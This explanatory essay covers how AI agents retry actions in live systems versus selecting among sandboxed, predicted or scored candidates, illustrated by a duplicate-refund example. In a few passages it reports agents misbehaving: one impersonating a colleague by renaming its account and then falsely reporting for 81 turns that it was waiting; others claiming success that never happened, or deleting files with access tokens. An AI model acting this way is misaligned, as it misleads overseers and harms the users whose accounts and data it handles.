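# Retrying actions in live environments versus selecting among simulated or predicted outcomes

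## How AI agents make several attempts and keep one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as by searching files, running code, changing records or sending messages. Agents often fail on a first try and succeed on a later one, so developers let them make several attempts and keep one. One way to do this is to let the agent act in the real system, look at what happened, and act again if the result is wrong. Another is to collect several candidate actions, estimate or test what each would do, and carry out only the one that looks best. Both methods can use the same model and complete the same task, but an agent that retries in the real system has already changed something each time it fails, while a rejected candidate may never have run.

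An *attempt* here means a candidate action or sequence of actions meant to complete a task. The *live environment* is the real system, where actions affect people, money, data or machines.

### The agent loop

The AI company Anthropic describes agents in *Building effective agents* as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The model receives a text containing its instructions, a description of each tool it may use, and a record of everything that has happened so far. It then writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a *tool call*, a short structured request such as "refund charge 1182", the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or after a set number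 of rounds.

Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model only produces text, so the harness determines whether a refund request goes to a payment company, a copy of the billing database or nowhere.

In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, an agent took about 8 steps and made 11 tool calls on average per user request. Tool results, rather than user messages, triggered most of the steps. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues counted 761 million model calls in a sample of 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from June 2026, or nearly 60 calls per session.

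### Why the same agent produces different attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens appear more often, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

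Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared pairs of runs by the same agent and found the first token where they differed, which was usually just after the shared instructions. Temperature 0 delayed the divergence considerably but didn't eliminate it. Tiny numerical differences in how servers execute a model can change which token is chosen when the options are nearly tied. In one pair of temperature 0 runs on a bug in the web framework Django, the reasoning gradually diverged into different strategies, and only one run fixed the bug.

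It is not rare for an agent to pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another under the same conditions. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, included two configurations that were identical until a simulated user stepped in, which happened only after a failed first attempt. Any difference between the first attempts was therefore noise. At temperature 0, one configuration passed and the other failed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent), and a second model's results differed on 12.7 percent.

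Longer tasks give an agent's runs more places to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, traces the differences between runs to decisions about which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form field, and whether to repeat a failed operation or move on. One model's three runs at the same task differed so much that one of them earned no points. But another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 three times in a row, so there is little reason to expect much from a fourth try.

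When an agent's attempts at a task vary, a developer can generate several and keep a good one. This *generate-and-select* procedure does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 98 percent of the time.

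Repeated attempts help less in practice than they would if an agent had the same chance of success on every task, because it may have almost no chance at some of them. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times, with an unchanged model and set-up, on 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Single runs passed about 27 percent of the time, and at least one of the three runs passed on 47 problems, or 44 percent. If the agent had had a 27 percent chance on every problem and the runs were independent, the expected figure would have been 61 percent. The agent passed all three runs on 14 of the 47 problems and only one or two runs on the other 33.

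Those 33 problems are the ones where selection can help, but only if there is a way to recognise a successful run. The benchmark's graders knew afterwards which runs had passed. Someone without that information would have to pick one of the three finished runs at random, which succeeds 27 percent of the time on average, so the extra attempts would not help.

### What a selection procedure consists of

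Candidate attempts usually come from sampling one model repeatedly, though a harness can also vary the prompt or call several models. The candidates can be generated independently in parallel, or in sequence, so that the model reads what went wrong with the last attempt before it writes the next. Anthropic describes a sequential version in which one model call writes a response and another criticises it, in repeated rounds. Even a plain retry produces a new candidate, because an agent's model writes the request afresh, whereas conventional software resends a failed request unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent's new request may differ from the original in content as well as form.

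Procedures also differ in where they try candidate actions. An attempt in the live environment shows the action's real result and has real consequences. A *sandbox* is an isolated copy of the system that developers can reset. Actions run there, but nothing outside it should change. A *world model* predicts what the environment would show after an action, without running the action. Some procedures score the proposed action as written, without running it or predicting its result.

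A *verifier* is anything that scores, accepts or rejects an attempt. It can be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a model trained to give scores, or an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge. When a harness generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the procedure is called *best-of-n*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides verifiers, which it calls graders, into code, language models and human experts. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can fail valid solutions that their writers did not foresee. Language models handle open-ended work better, but they cost more and can return different verdicts on the same attempt. Human experts are slow and expensive, but their judgments are the standard for the other two.

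The evidence a verifier checks matters as much as the type of verifier. An agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation, so a verifier that reads only the closing message can accept a failure. A verifier can also reject a good result. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the test as written marked it as a failure.

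The last component is a stopping rule. The harness may draw a fixed number of candidates, continue until the verifier accepts one, or halt after a set number of rounds. Many agents stop when the model judges the task complete, and this judgement can be poor. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended. The account kept its new name. The researchers also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the crucial error appeared before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it.

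### The running example: a duplicate charge

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice for one order. The billing system lists charges 1182 and 1183, a minute apart, at $40 each. An agent has to issue exactly one $40 refund and send the customer exactly one accurate email confirming it. It has separate tools for looking up charges, issuing refunds and sending email.

The first attempt might go wrong, with the agent refunding both charges and emailing the customer that $80 is on its way. In the live billing system, the shop has then given away an order for nothing and promised the customer the money in writing. The agent may well check the account afterwards and notice that no payment remains, but it can't just make the correct attempt, because the refunds have already changed the account. It would have to collect $40 again, perhaps with the customer's permission, and send a second email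 retracting the first. Resetting the agent doesn't help because, as Wang and colleagues explain, restoring an agent's own state leaves its outside effects in place, and a restored agent can even issue the same payment again. If the harness only scores the attempt without carrying it out, the two refunds and the email exist only as text. A verifier compares them with the list of charges, finds one refund too many and gives a low score. The harness then discards the candidate and considers another, and the shop loses only a little computing time.

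That outcome depends on the verifier giving the double refund a low score. If the verifier passes it, the harness sends it to the live system and the shop loses the same amount as before. It is easy to build a verifier that makes this mistake. Anthropic's illustrative checks for a similar support task require that the refund be no more than $100 and that the records show a processed refund and a resolved ticket. The checks weren't written with duplicate charges in mind, and an agent that refunded both $40 charges and closed the ticket would pass all three.

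### Agents with real accounts and long hours

A few years ago, language models usually produced text on a screen, which a person could ignore. Agents now act through people's accounts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys systems that keep permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments between sessions, and warns that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. An agent's work can also continue after people stop paying attention to it. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Kiran Prakash, 2026) uses as its main example an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. The agent gathers quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. In the meantime, calls to the supplier may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or never.

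The best figures on running time come from OpenAI's coding and office agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly users multiplied more than fivefold between January and June 2026. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee who used it had agents at work for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day by running several agents at once, which is too much for anyone to watch every step. OpenAI is an extreme case, with cheap access and expert users, and running times elsewhere were much lower.

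These agents still fail often enough that how they handle failed attempts matters. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The remaining tasks ended in failure or needed a person's help.

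Most actions are harmless or easy to reverse. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified nearly a million tool calls from the company's customers. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, although Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is the second half of the refund task.

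## Observed and predicted success as grounds for choosing

An agent can't unsend an email, but it can write five drafts and choose one. Whether the other four do any harm depends on whether they went to customers, to a test inbox, or nowhere. How good the chosen draft is likely to be depends on the information the harness had when it chose. Treating these two questions as a single contrast between trying things for real and thinking first gives wrong answers in many ordinary cases.

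### Where the attempt runs and what the choice rests on

Running a candidate attempt *a* changes the live environment from its present condition, *W*, to a new condition, *a*(*W*). A "choice" here is a decision to run an attempt, to keep its result, or to stop trying. A choice rests on an *observed outcome* if the harness makes it after *a* has run, using information from the environment about *a*(*W*). It rests on a *predicted outcome* if the harness instead uses an estimate of *a*(*W*) from any source.

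The refund task from the previous section, in which a shop charged a customer $40 twice and owes one refund, can illustrate each combination.

| Where the attempt runs | What the choice rests on | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Live environment | Observed outcome | The agent refunds both charges, checks the account, finds no payment left and tries to repair the damage |
| Live environment | Predicted outcome | The agent issues one refund, receives the reply "accepted" and closes the case, expecting the $40 to arrive |
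| Sandbox | Observed outcome in the copy, used as a prediction about the live system | The agent refunds both charges in a copy of the billing database, and the harness finds two refunds there, resets the copy and drops the attempt |
| World model | Predicted outcome | A model forecasts that the account would show two refunds and no payment, and the harness drops the attempt |
| Nowhere | Predicted outcome | A verifier compares the text of the two refund requests with the list of charges and gives a low score |

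The accepted refund is the least obvious entry because the agent observes only the payment company's reply. The money may take days to reach the customer's bank, and the agent stops well before then. So acting in the live environment doesn't guarantee that anyone has seen the result that matters.

A world model predicts an action's outcome without running the action, so the outcome is never observed. An attempt that exists only as text also has no observed outcome, unless the text is itself the product.

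Live attempts also start from different conditions than candidates judged in advance. If the agent begins in condition *W*₀, its first live attempt produces *W*₁, and its second must start from *W*₁. Refunding only charge 1183 was correct at the start, but after the double refund it is an error because there is nothing left to refund. The agent's second attempt is therefore at a new problem, often a harder one. Candidates that a harness scores beforehand all start from *W*₀, provided the environment does not change in the meantime. If the customer's bank reverses one of the charges during scoring, the scores are based on an outdated account state.

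### Four classes of reversibility

An agent that misspells a database query in the live system gets an error message and tries again. To explain why that failure is harmless and the double refund isn't, we need to consider how far an action can be undone, in addition to the two questions above.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. The paper addresses users who change their minds while an agent is working, but a failed attempt creates the same problem, because the agent has already done things that conflict with what someone wants.

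- *Read-only* actions leave the world as it was. Reading a file and querying a database are their examples.
- *Exactly undoable* actions have an inverse, a second action that restores the earlier state. Deleting a newly created file undoes creating it.
- *Compensable* actions have no inverse, but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. The agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a booking and pay the fee.
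- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one at prohibitive cost. A settled financial transaction belongs here, and so does deleting the only copy of some data.

Zhai and colleagues call the read-only class "idempotent", but the term is too broad. In computing, an operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Read-only actions meet that condition, but so do many actions that change the world, such as closing a support ticket, and even some irreversible ones, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

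The two properties protect against different accidents. Payment services often accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the agent's connection drops and it resends a $40 refund under the same key, the customer is refunded only once. But the key doesn't help if the agent asked for the wrong refund. From here on, "idempotent" has its usual meaning, and "read-only" refers to the first class.

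Some steps of the refund task are hard to classify. Looking up the charges is read-only. A mistaken refund is compensable if the customer agrees to pay again, so its class depends partly on the customer. Zhai and colleagues count the email as compensable by a correction, whereas Anthropic's study of agent autonomy used an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. I don't think either is mistaken, because the definition of "compensable" refers to an acceptable state, and someone has to decide what is acceptable. A correction may be enough if the email promised $80 instead of $40, but not if it contained another customer's home address, because a later message can't undo the disclosure.

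Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of a task's tools that are read-only or exactly undoable. Only the refund agent's tool for looking up charges qualifies, out of three, so its ratio is 1/3. They infer that in a run of *n* actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ratio) × *n*, which would be six in a run of nine. That would follow if the agent called its tools equally often, but the ratio doesn't account for how often each tool is used. An agent that looks up charges seven times, issues one refund and sends one email has taken only two such actions.

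The central claim is that no algorithm can avoid the cost of a compensable action that turns out to be wrong. This follows directly from the definitions, as acknowledged in the proof. The claim applies only once the action has run, so a harness that rejects the double refund beforehand has nothing to compensate.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades reversibility instead of sorting it into classes. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before each tool call runs, a gate looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensation loses part of its score for fees or other residue, and an action with irreversible or outside effects scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. For example, a refund might be undone by charging the customer again. If the person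 writing the rules gave that step a loss of 0.3, the refund would score at most 0.7 and the gate would block it.

An email would probably count as an outside effect and score 0. One refund with an accurate email and two refunds with a false one would then both score 0, so reversibility alone can't identify the second as the mistake. Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with six models in three domains. In the airline domain, it raised the average task score of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18. But only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain improved, and the retail score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The researchers don't establish why, and they note that task scores don't measure prevented harm. Still, a gate that checks only whether an action can be undone will block some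 actions that the customer needs.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

Resetting the refund agent doesn't reverse the refunds it has issued. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's *epistemic state* (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the *world state* (the changes its actions have made outside it). The harness can always restore an earlier epistemic state by cutting the text off at that point, but it can restore the world state only to the extent that the actions can be undone. Their two states exclude the computing time and hours spent, which no rollback can recover.

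Problems arise when the two states no longer match. Suppose the harness cuts the refund agent's text back to the moment before the double refund. The agent now has a record of two charges and no refunds, while the billing system has two refunds and no remaining payment. The agent's next step, refunding charge 1183, is sensible given this record. A restored agent can repeat a payment in this way, as Wang and colleagues warned.

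The reverse mismatch can happen after a trial in a sandbox. The harness resets the sandbox but keeps the agent's text, usually so that the agent can learn from the error messages. But the text also records a refund of charge 1182, and unless the harness marks that refund as a rehearsal, the agent may conclude that the customer already has the money and skip the real refund.

If the agent saves a note to a file, the note is part of the world state, so cutting the text doesn't remove it. A customer's memory of an email is also part of the world state. Engineers have built checkpoint and undo systems for files and databases, but not for what a person has read.

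### Cases that strain the definition

Coding agents usually work with unit tests, short programs that check whether parts of a larger program behave as they should. The harness runs them in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The changed program actually runs there, so the agent selects on observed outcomes, but it observes them in a copy of the live system. A developer who puts the change into the live product because the tests passed is predicting that the product will behave the same way. That prediction can fail because the tests check the wrong thing, or because the live system differs from the container, perhaps by having a much larger database.

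A proof checker's verdict is an observed outcome rather than a prediction, even though the check affects no person, account or machine. The checker examines a mathematical proof written in a formal language and verifies that each step follows by fixed rules. The file it examines is the finished product, so there is no live environment in which the proof might turn out to be invalid after all. Someone must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem that the mathematician had in mind. And if an engineer relies on the proof to show that a pump's control software is safe, the pump is a live environment, and the proof's assumptions about it may or may not be true.

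Software companies often release a new version to 1 percent of their users and watch for problems before giving it to the rest. For the 1 percent, this is an attempt in the live environment with an observed outcome, and a fault can do them real harm, such as deleting their photographs. The same outcome serves as a prediction for the other 99 percent. The prediction is fairly good because the evidence comes from the live system, but some faults appear only when everyone uses the new version at once. Whether success is observed or predicted can therefore depend on whose outcome we mean, and such a release is a rehearsal only for the users who don't have the new version yet.

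When an agent shows an employee a draft email for approval, the employee acts as a verifier and decides by predicting how the customer will take the message. The email hasn't been sent, but showing the draft is itself an action in the live environment. If the draft contains a customer's medical details, the employee has now seen them, and rejecting the draft won't change that.

Zhai and colleagues list opening a web page as an example of a read-only action, and for most purposes they're right. Still, the site's server may record the visit, and some links confirm an order or cancel a subscription when anyone opens them. Kang and colleagues allow an entry in an audit trail to count as a loss, so on their scale a record of the visit can count as a small loss. Whether it should depends on who opens the page. A shopper comparing prices doesn't care about a line in a log, but an investigator who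 opens a suspect's page may have revealed the investigation. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the world to track before classifying an action as read-only.

A purchase with free returns is reversible for a limited time. Kang and colleagues use the term *bounded reversibility* for actions that count as reversible if a stated condition holds. Their gate checks the condition before the action runs, but a purchase can be returned only if the return window is still open when somebody notices the mistake. If an agent orders the wrong part and the complaint comes five weeks later, after the window has closed, the purchase is irreversible even though it looked reversible when it was made. Even a prompt return isn't an exact inverse of the purchase if someone has to pack the part and a production line has stood idle without it.

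### Campbell: substitutes for trial and error

The idea of replacing trials with ones that take less effort or risk is much older than AI agents. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in 1960 and developed it in 1974, in a theory meant to cover everything from evolution to science. Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, quotes the 1974 text at length. Campbell held that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention: one process produces variations without information about which will work, and another keeps the ones that do. He called the shortcuts that organisms have acquired *vicarious* processes. These still involve trial and error, but the trials substitute for moving about in the world or for life and death in evolution.

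Cziko illustrates this with a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. Feeling along the walls, he may trip over furniture or fall down the stairs. With a long cane he still searches by trial and error, but the cane reaches the stairs before he does. In Campbell's account, thought goes a step further and comes very close to choosing on a predicted outcome. An animal tries out possible movements in its head, selects among them by substitute criteria, and then performs the one that succeeded in thought, though contact with the environment may still correct it.

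Campbell added that the shortcuts are products of earlier trial and error. So is a verifier trained on past attempts, which can warn against the double refund partly because earlier attempts went wrong. Selecting on predictions therefore still requires observed failures, but it can reuse old ones, which may have happened in a sandbox or at another shop.

Even so, "vicarious" doesn't mean "predicted". Werner Callebaut and Rupert Riedl, introducing the Campbell memorial issue of Evolution and Cognition (1997), quote an account in which the most familiar case of vicarious selection is ordinary trial-and-error learning. Pleasure and pain select behaviour in place of natural selection, so the animal can learn without dying. By that standard, an agent that refunds both charges, notices the mistake and tries again is already selecting vicariously, because the mistake didn't put the shop out of business.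 Campbell distinguishes death from any milder consequence, but the distinction needed here is between a real $40 loss and a forecast of one. The cane also belongs with real trials, because it touches the actual floor. It is more like the agent's live lookup of the charges, which provides an observation through a nearly harmless action.

*The Organization of Knowledge*, a critique of Campbell's theory, makes the philosophical objection that the theory doesn't explain what makes one process a stand-in for another. The same issue arises in practice with verifiers. A harness can score any refund request, but the score predicts the outcome only if it tends to be higher for requests that would turn out well.

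### Dennett: Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

The best-known version of the idea is the "Tower of Generate-and-Test" in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), which has a different kind of creature on each floor. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which natural selection tests. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Dennett calls this a fine capacity "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". Popperian creatures reject bad actions before performing them. Their name comes from Karl Popper's remark that such a design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

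Dennett then argues that a creature that hasn't yet acted must get its feedback from an "inner environment" that usually favours the same actions the real world would. This inner environment must contain a great deal of information about the real world, and Dennett says that nothing else, short of magic, could make the preselection worth having. The value of choosing among predicted outcomes therefore depends on the predictor's accuracy, and deliberating for longer does not make up for an inner environment that gets the world wrong.

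Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly, counting any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter its actions before trying them. Godfrey-Smith argues that the creature needs an internal way to assess an action's *consequences*, because otherwise the action is still tested only in the environment.

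The objection also narrows the definition used here. A harness might have a rule that blocks every refund over $100. The rule is a verifier, but it doesn't estimate what a particular refund would do. It would pass both $40 refunds whatever their effect on the customer's account, so a choice made by this rule is based on neither an observed nor a predicted outcome.

Assessing consequences also takes more than knowing which events go together. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of wind shaking fruit from a branch. One creature learns to look for fruit on windy days, while another realises that it could shake the branch itself. In an experiment modelled on this situation, two-year-old children worked out the new action, but New Caledonian crows did not. A verifier trained on a shop's records could likewise learn only which events go together. If the shop gave full refunds only to customers who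 had returned their goods, and those cases ended well, the verifier might associate full refunds with good outcomes and approve one for a customer who has kept the goods.

Dennett's creatures don't map neatly onto agents. Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" from the start, and Dennett (2018) still described it as an idealized picture of a few landmark differences. Skinnerian learning, for example, changes how the creature will behave in future, whereas an agent in a retry loop may keep the same weights throughout. If it does, then once the harness deletes its text, the agent is as likely to make the double refund as it was before.

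The tower also has no floor for sandboxes, where an agent acts on a copy instead of risking the original or only imagining the result. Dennett warns against imagining the inner environment as a replica of the world, because a little stove in the head would then have to be hot enough to burn a little finger. A sandbox is something like that replica. When an agent deletes a file there, the file is gone until the harness resets the copy, but the real file is untouched.

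### Demski: selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Its standard example of *selection* is a search algorithm that constructs a possible solution, gets feedback on it, and tries another. The algorithm can examine any option, earlier choices don't spoil later ones, and only the final output matters. The standard example of *control* is a heat-seeking missile. It follows a single path, and each turn affects where it can go next.

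The retry loop in the live billing system is control in this sense, because the double refund changes what the agent can do afterwards. Scoring ten candidate refunds and discarding nine is selection. An agent can do both, as a chess program does when it searches through many moves and then plays one. Demski points out that such a search is limited by its model of the environment, while the agent's success depends on the true consequences. A commenter on the post went further, saying that if the model doesn't match the world, the system may search thoroughly and still fail to optimize anything outside itself.

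Demski looks for a single feature that separates selection from control and doesn't find a satisfactory one. Good feedback isn't enough, since a thermostat that reads the temperature perfectly is still a controller. It also isn't enough for earlier choices to leave later options unchanged. In Demski's counterexample, the multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the machines doesn't change them, but the player gets the actual result of every pull, so every choice counts. A release to 1 percent of users is similar, because those users experience its actual effects.

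The contrast between caring only about the end result and caring about every result along the way comes closer to the distinction between predicted and observed success, but the two classify evolution differently. Demski counts evolution as selection, although it tests successive generations of organisms in the real world. Here it counts as repeated attempts in a live environment, because the outcomes are observed. An agent that rewrites a query to a live database until it gets the right rows is also selecting by most of Demski's criteria, because the failed queries have no lasting effects, but it observes results rather than predicting them. Demski's distinction therefore depends more on whether failed attempts have lasting consequences than on the evidence behind the choice.

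A later post by another writer, *Control vs Selection*, gives two examples of selection that differ in this way. In one, somebody looks for a target with a device that can teleport them to any point in space and back, so they see what is actually at each place. In the other, somebody considers several blueprints but builds only one house, so they have to judge the houses from drawings. Both can drop a bad option easily, but the traveller can do so only because the device also brings them back.

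## Retry loops in live systems

An agent that retries in a live system has to work out what its last action did, often from a brief or ambiguous reply, before it can choose the next one.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the refund agent has refunded charge 1182 and now has to email the customer. It calls its email tool and waits for a response. If the tool returns a message number, the email probably went out. If it returns an error about a missing address, the mail server probably rejected the email. If the harness stops waiting before any reply arrives (a *timeout*), the agent can't tell whether the email went out.

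The model then infers what happened and chooses its next step. It can resend the same request or correct the address first. If it notices a mistake in an email it has already sent, it can try to correct it with a second one. It can also post a message in the customer's account instead, ask a person for help, or stop and report what it couldn't do.

A *blind retry* repeats the request without checking whether the first one worked. This is safe if the operation is idempotent, or if the error proves that nothing happened. Otherwise, an agent emailing a customer may send the same message twice. With *verify-then-retry*, the agent first checks the Sent folder and resends only if the email isn't there. This prevents a duplicate only if the folder is up to date.

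Switching to a different action is also risky, because the abandoned one may have worked. For example, a request to refund charge 1182 might time out, leading the agent to refund charge 1183 instead. If the first request went through, the customer receives both refunds, totaling $80. An idempotency key on each refund wouldn't prevent this, because the payment company has received two different valid requests.

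Keys can also fail on a plain retry. Wang and colleagues warn that the model rewrites the request each time, so a key computed from the original may not match the new version.

An agent's attempt to repair a problem can make it worse. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that noticed a process overloading the computer and responded by launching more background servers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports a case in which an agent corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it, losing every server configuration and access token inside. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes the same pattern in outage-response systems, where an agent makes one wrong decision and then bases further actions on it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, an agent or tool flagged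 a problem in 31 percent, but no response removed the bad state. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it leaves out the repairs that worked.

### How the risk adds up

In a live retry loop, each extra attempt raises the chance of harm as well as the chance of success. If each attempt independently has a probability *q* of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful attempt among *k* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, the same formula as for pass@k. If *q* is 2 percent, the chance of harm is about 10 percent over five attempts and about 33 percent over twenty.

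A retry loop usually stops at the first success, so harder tasks tend to take more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of whether it does harm, and the agent continues until it succeeds, the chance that it does harm at some point is *q* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*). With *q* still at 2 percent, an agent that succeeds three times in four has a total risk of 2.6 percent, barely above the risk of a single attempt. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty has a total risk of 29 percent. Most of the risk therefore comes from letting an agent keep retrying tasks at which it rarely succeeds.

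The independence assumption is doubtful. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and ran current models on them. For 208 sessions that ended in harm, they went back to the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, given the same text. Only 14 sessions involved slips that the model seldom repeated. The harm depended mostly on the agent's situation, as differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2 percent for differences between models.

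If one task in fifty contains a trap that the agent hits on every attempt, and the other tasks are safe, the average chance of harm per attempt, *q*, is still 2 percent. But twenty attempts at a randomly chosen task then have a 2 percent chance of causing harm, compared with 33 percent if the attempts were independent, although the agent may hit the same trap twenty times. The risk can also grow with each attempt if the agent tries ordinary routes first and has only drastic ones left. The 33 percent figure illustrates how quickly small independent risks accumulate and is not an estimate for a particular agent.

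### What a timeout leaves open

When an agent's request to send an email times out, the mail server may never have received the request, may have sent the email but had its reply lost, or may still be working on the request and send the email a minute later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, so a loop that is supposed to select on observed outcomes often has none to use.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a sandbox called LIMBO to test how agents handle this. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In one of its twelve types of task, which is nearly the same as the refund example, the agent must refund a specified duplicate charge, leave the original alone, and send one email. The instructions say that the agent's tools act on live production systems, and most end with a request for every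 action to happen exactly once. The agent can read records, wait on a simulated clock, or escalate to a simulated operator, who answers truthfully after 15 minutes.

Li injected twelve kinds of fault between the agent and the services, including lost replies, server errors, half-finished batches and outages. A ledger recorded every actual effect, so no model had to judge the results. An episode counted as an exactly-once success only if the agent did each required action exactly as many times as required. A double charge still counted as a duplicate if the agent later refunded it. Li graded 25,930 episodes across nine models, several harnesses and different rules for the services.

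The table gives the duplicate rates of the six models that Li counts as frontier models, for four of the faults.

| What really happened | What the agent received | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried out the request, but its reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried out the request but returned an error | Server error | 8% |
| The request was still in flight, and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
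| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The low figure for lost replies shows that verify-then-retry works when the record is accurate. The frontier models usually checked the record before resending, saw that the action had gone through, and did not repeat it. Two weaker models checked less often and duplicated 18 percent of these writes, and 47 percent after a misleading server error.

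The same habit caused duplicates when the request was still in flight. The agent looked for the post or the email, correctly found nothing, and sent another. Of the 297 episodes in which an agent resent an in-flight request within a minute of the timeout, 69 percent ended with a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate, nearly always with a service whose records lag. The simulated Sent folder, for example, can take two minutes to show a new email, and agents tended to wait that long after the timeout. But an email that goes out 90 seconds after the request may not appear until three and a half minutes after the request.

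Frontier models duplicated fewer writes when the service offered no list of past actions. Without one, they escalated to the operator in 87 percent of the faulty episodes and duplicated the write in 13 percent. They duplicated it in 28 percent of episodes with a fully up-to-date record and in 31 percent with a lagging one. The agents took an empty record as a reason to resend the write, but asked the operator when they had no record to check.

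The 74 percent figure for double delivery mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's operations have no protection against repeats, because the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to suspect a problem. Nearly every model, weak or strong, scored 74 or 75 percent. In-flight requests leave more room for judgment, and the frontier models ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7. Across the two faults together, Li attributes 81 percent of the explained variation to the services' rules and only 8 percent to the model. That probably gives the models slightly too little credit on in-flight requests, since an agent that declines to resend avoids the duplicate. In one recorded run, GPT-6 Astra escalated after a post timed out, and the post appeared once. The operator's 15-minute delay also helps here, because a request that takes 90 seconds has gone through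 by then.

This evidence, the most detailed available on retrying in live systems, comes from a sandbox. It would be hard to collect otherwise, since the test could not be run by charging thousands of real customers twice. The percentages apply to episodes in which Li deliberately caused a fault, and agents produced no duplicates in fault-free episodes. How often a deployed agent duplicates a payment therefore also depends on how often real services fail in these ways, which LIMBO doesn't measure. The request to act exactly once also made agents more careful than they might be for an ordinary user. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58 to 71 percent on in-flight requests.

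### Why checking first isn't enough

Li proves that the trouble with in-flight requests can arise with any model. The first of two propositions concerns an action that isn't idempotent and that the service accepts without a key, such as sending the email. It compares two possible worlds after the email request times out. In one, the request is lost, and in the other, the mail server sends the email after a delay *δ*. The Sent folder shows new emails only after a lag *λ*, so anything the agent looks up before *δ* + *λ* has passed is the same in both worlds.

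Any policy that is certain to complete the task in the first world within some time *T* must send the email again before *T*, because nothing else completes the task there. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, an agent in the second world has seen exactly the same things up to the moment of resending, so it also sends the email again. The original then goes out as well, and the customer gets two emails.

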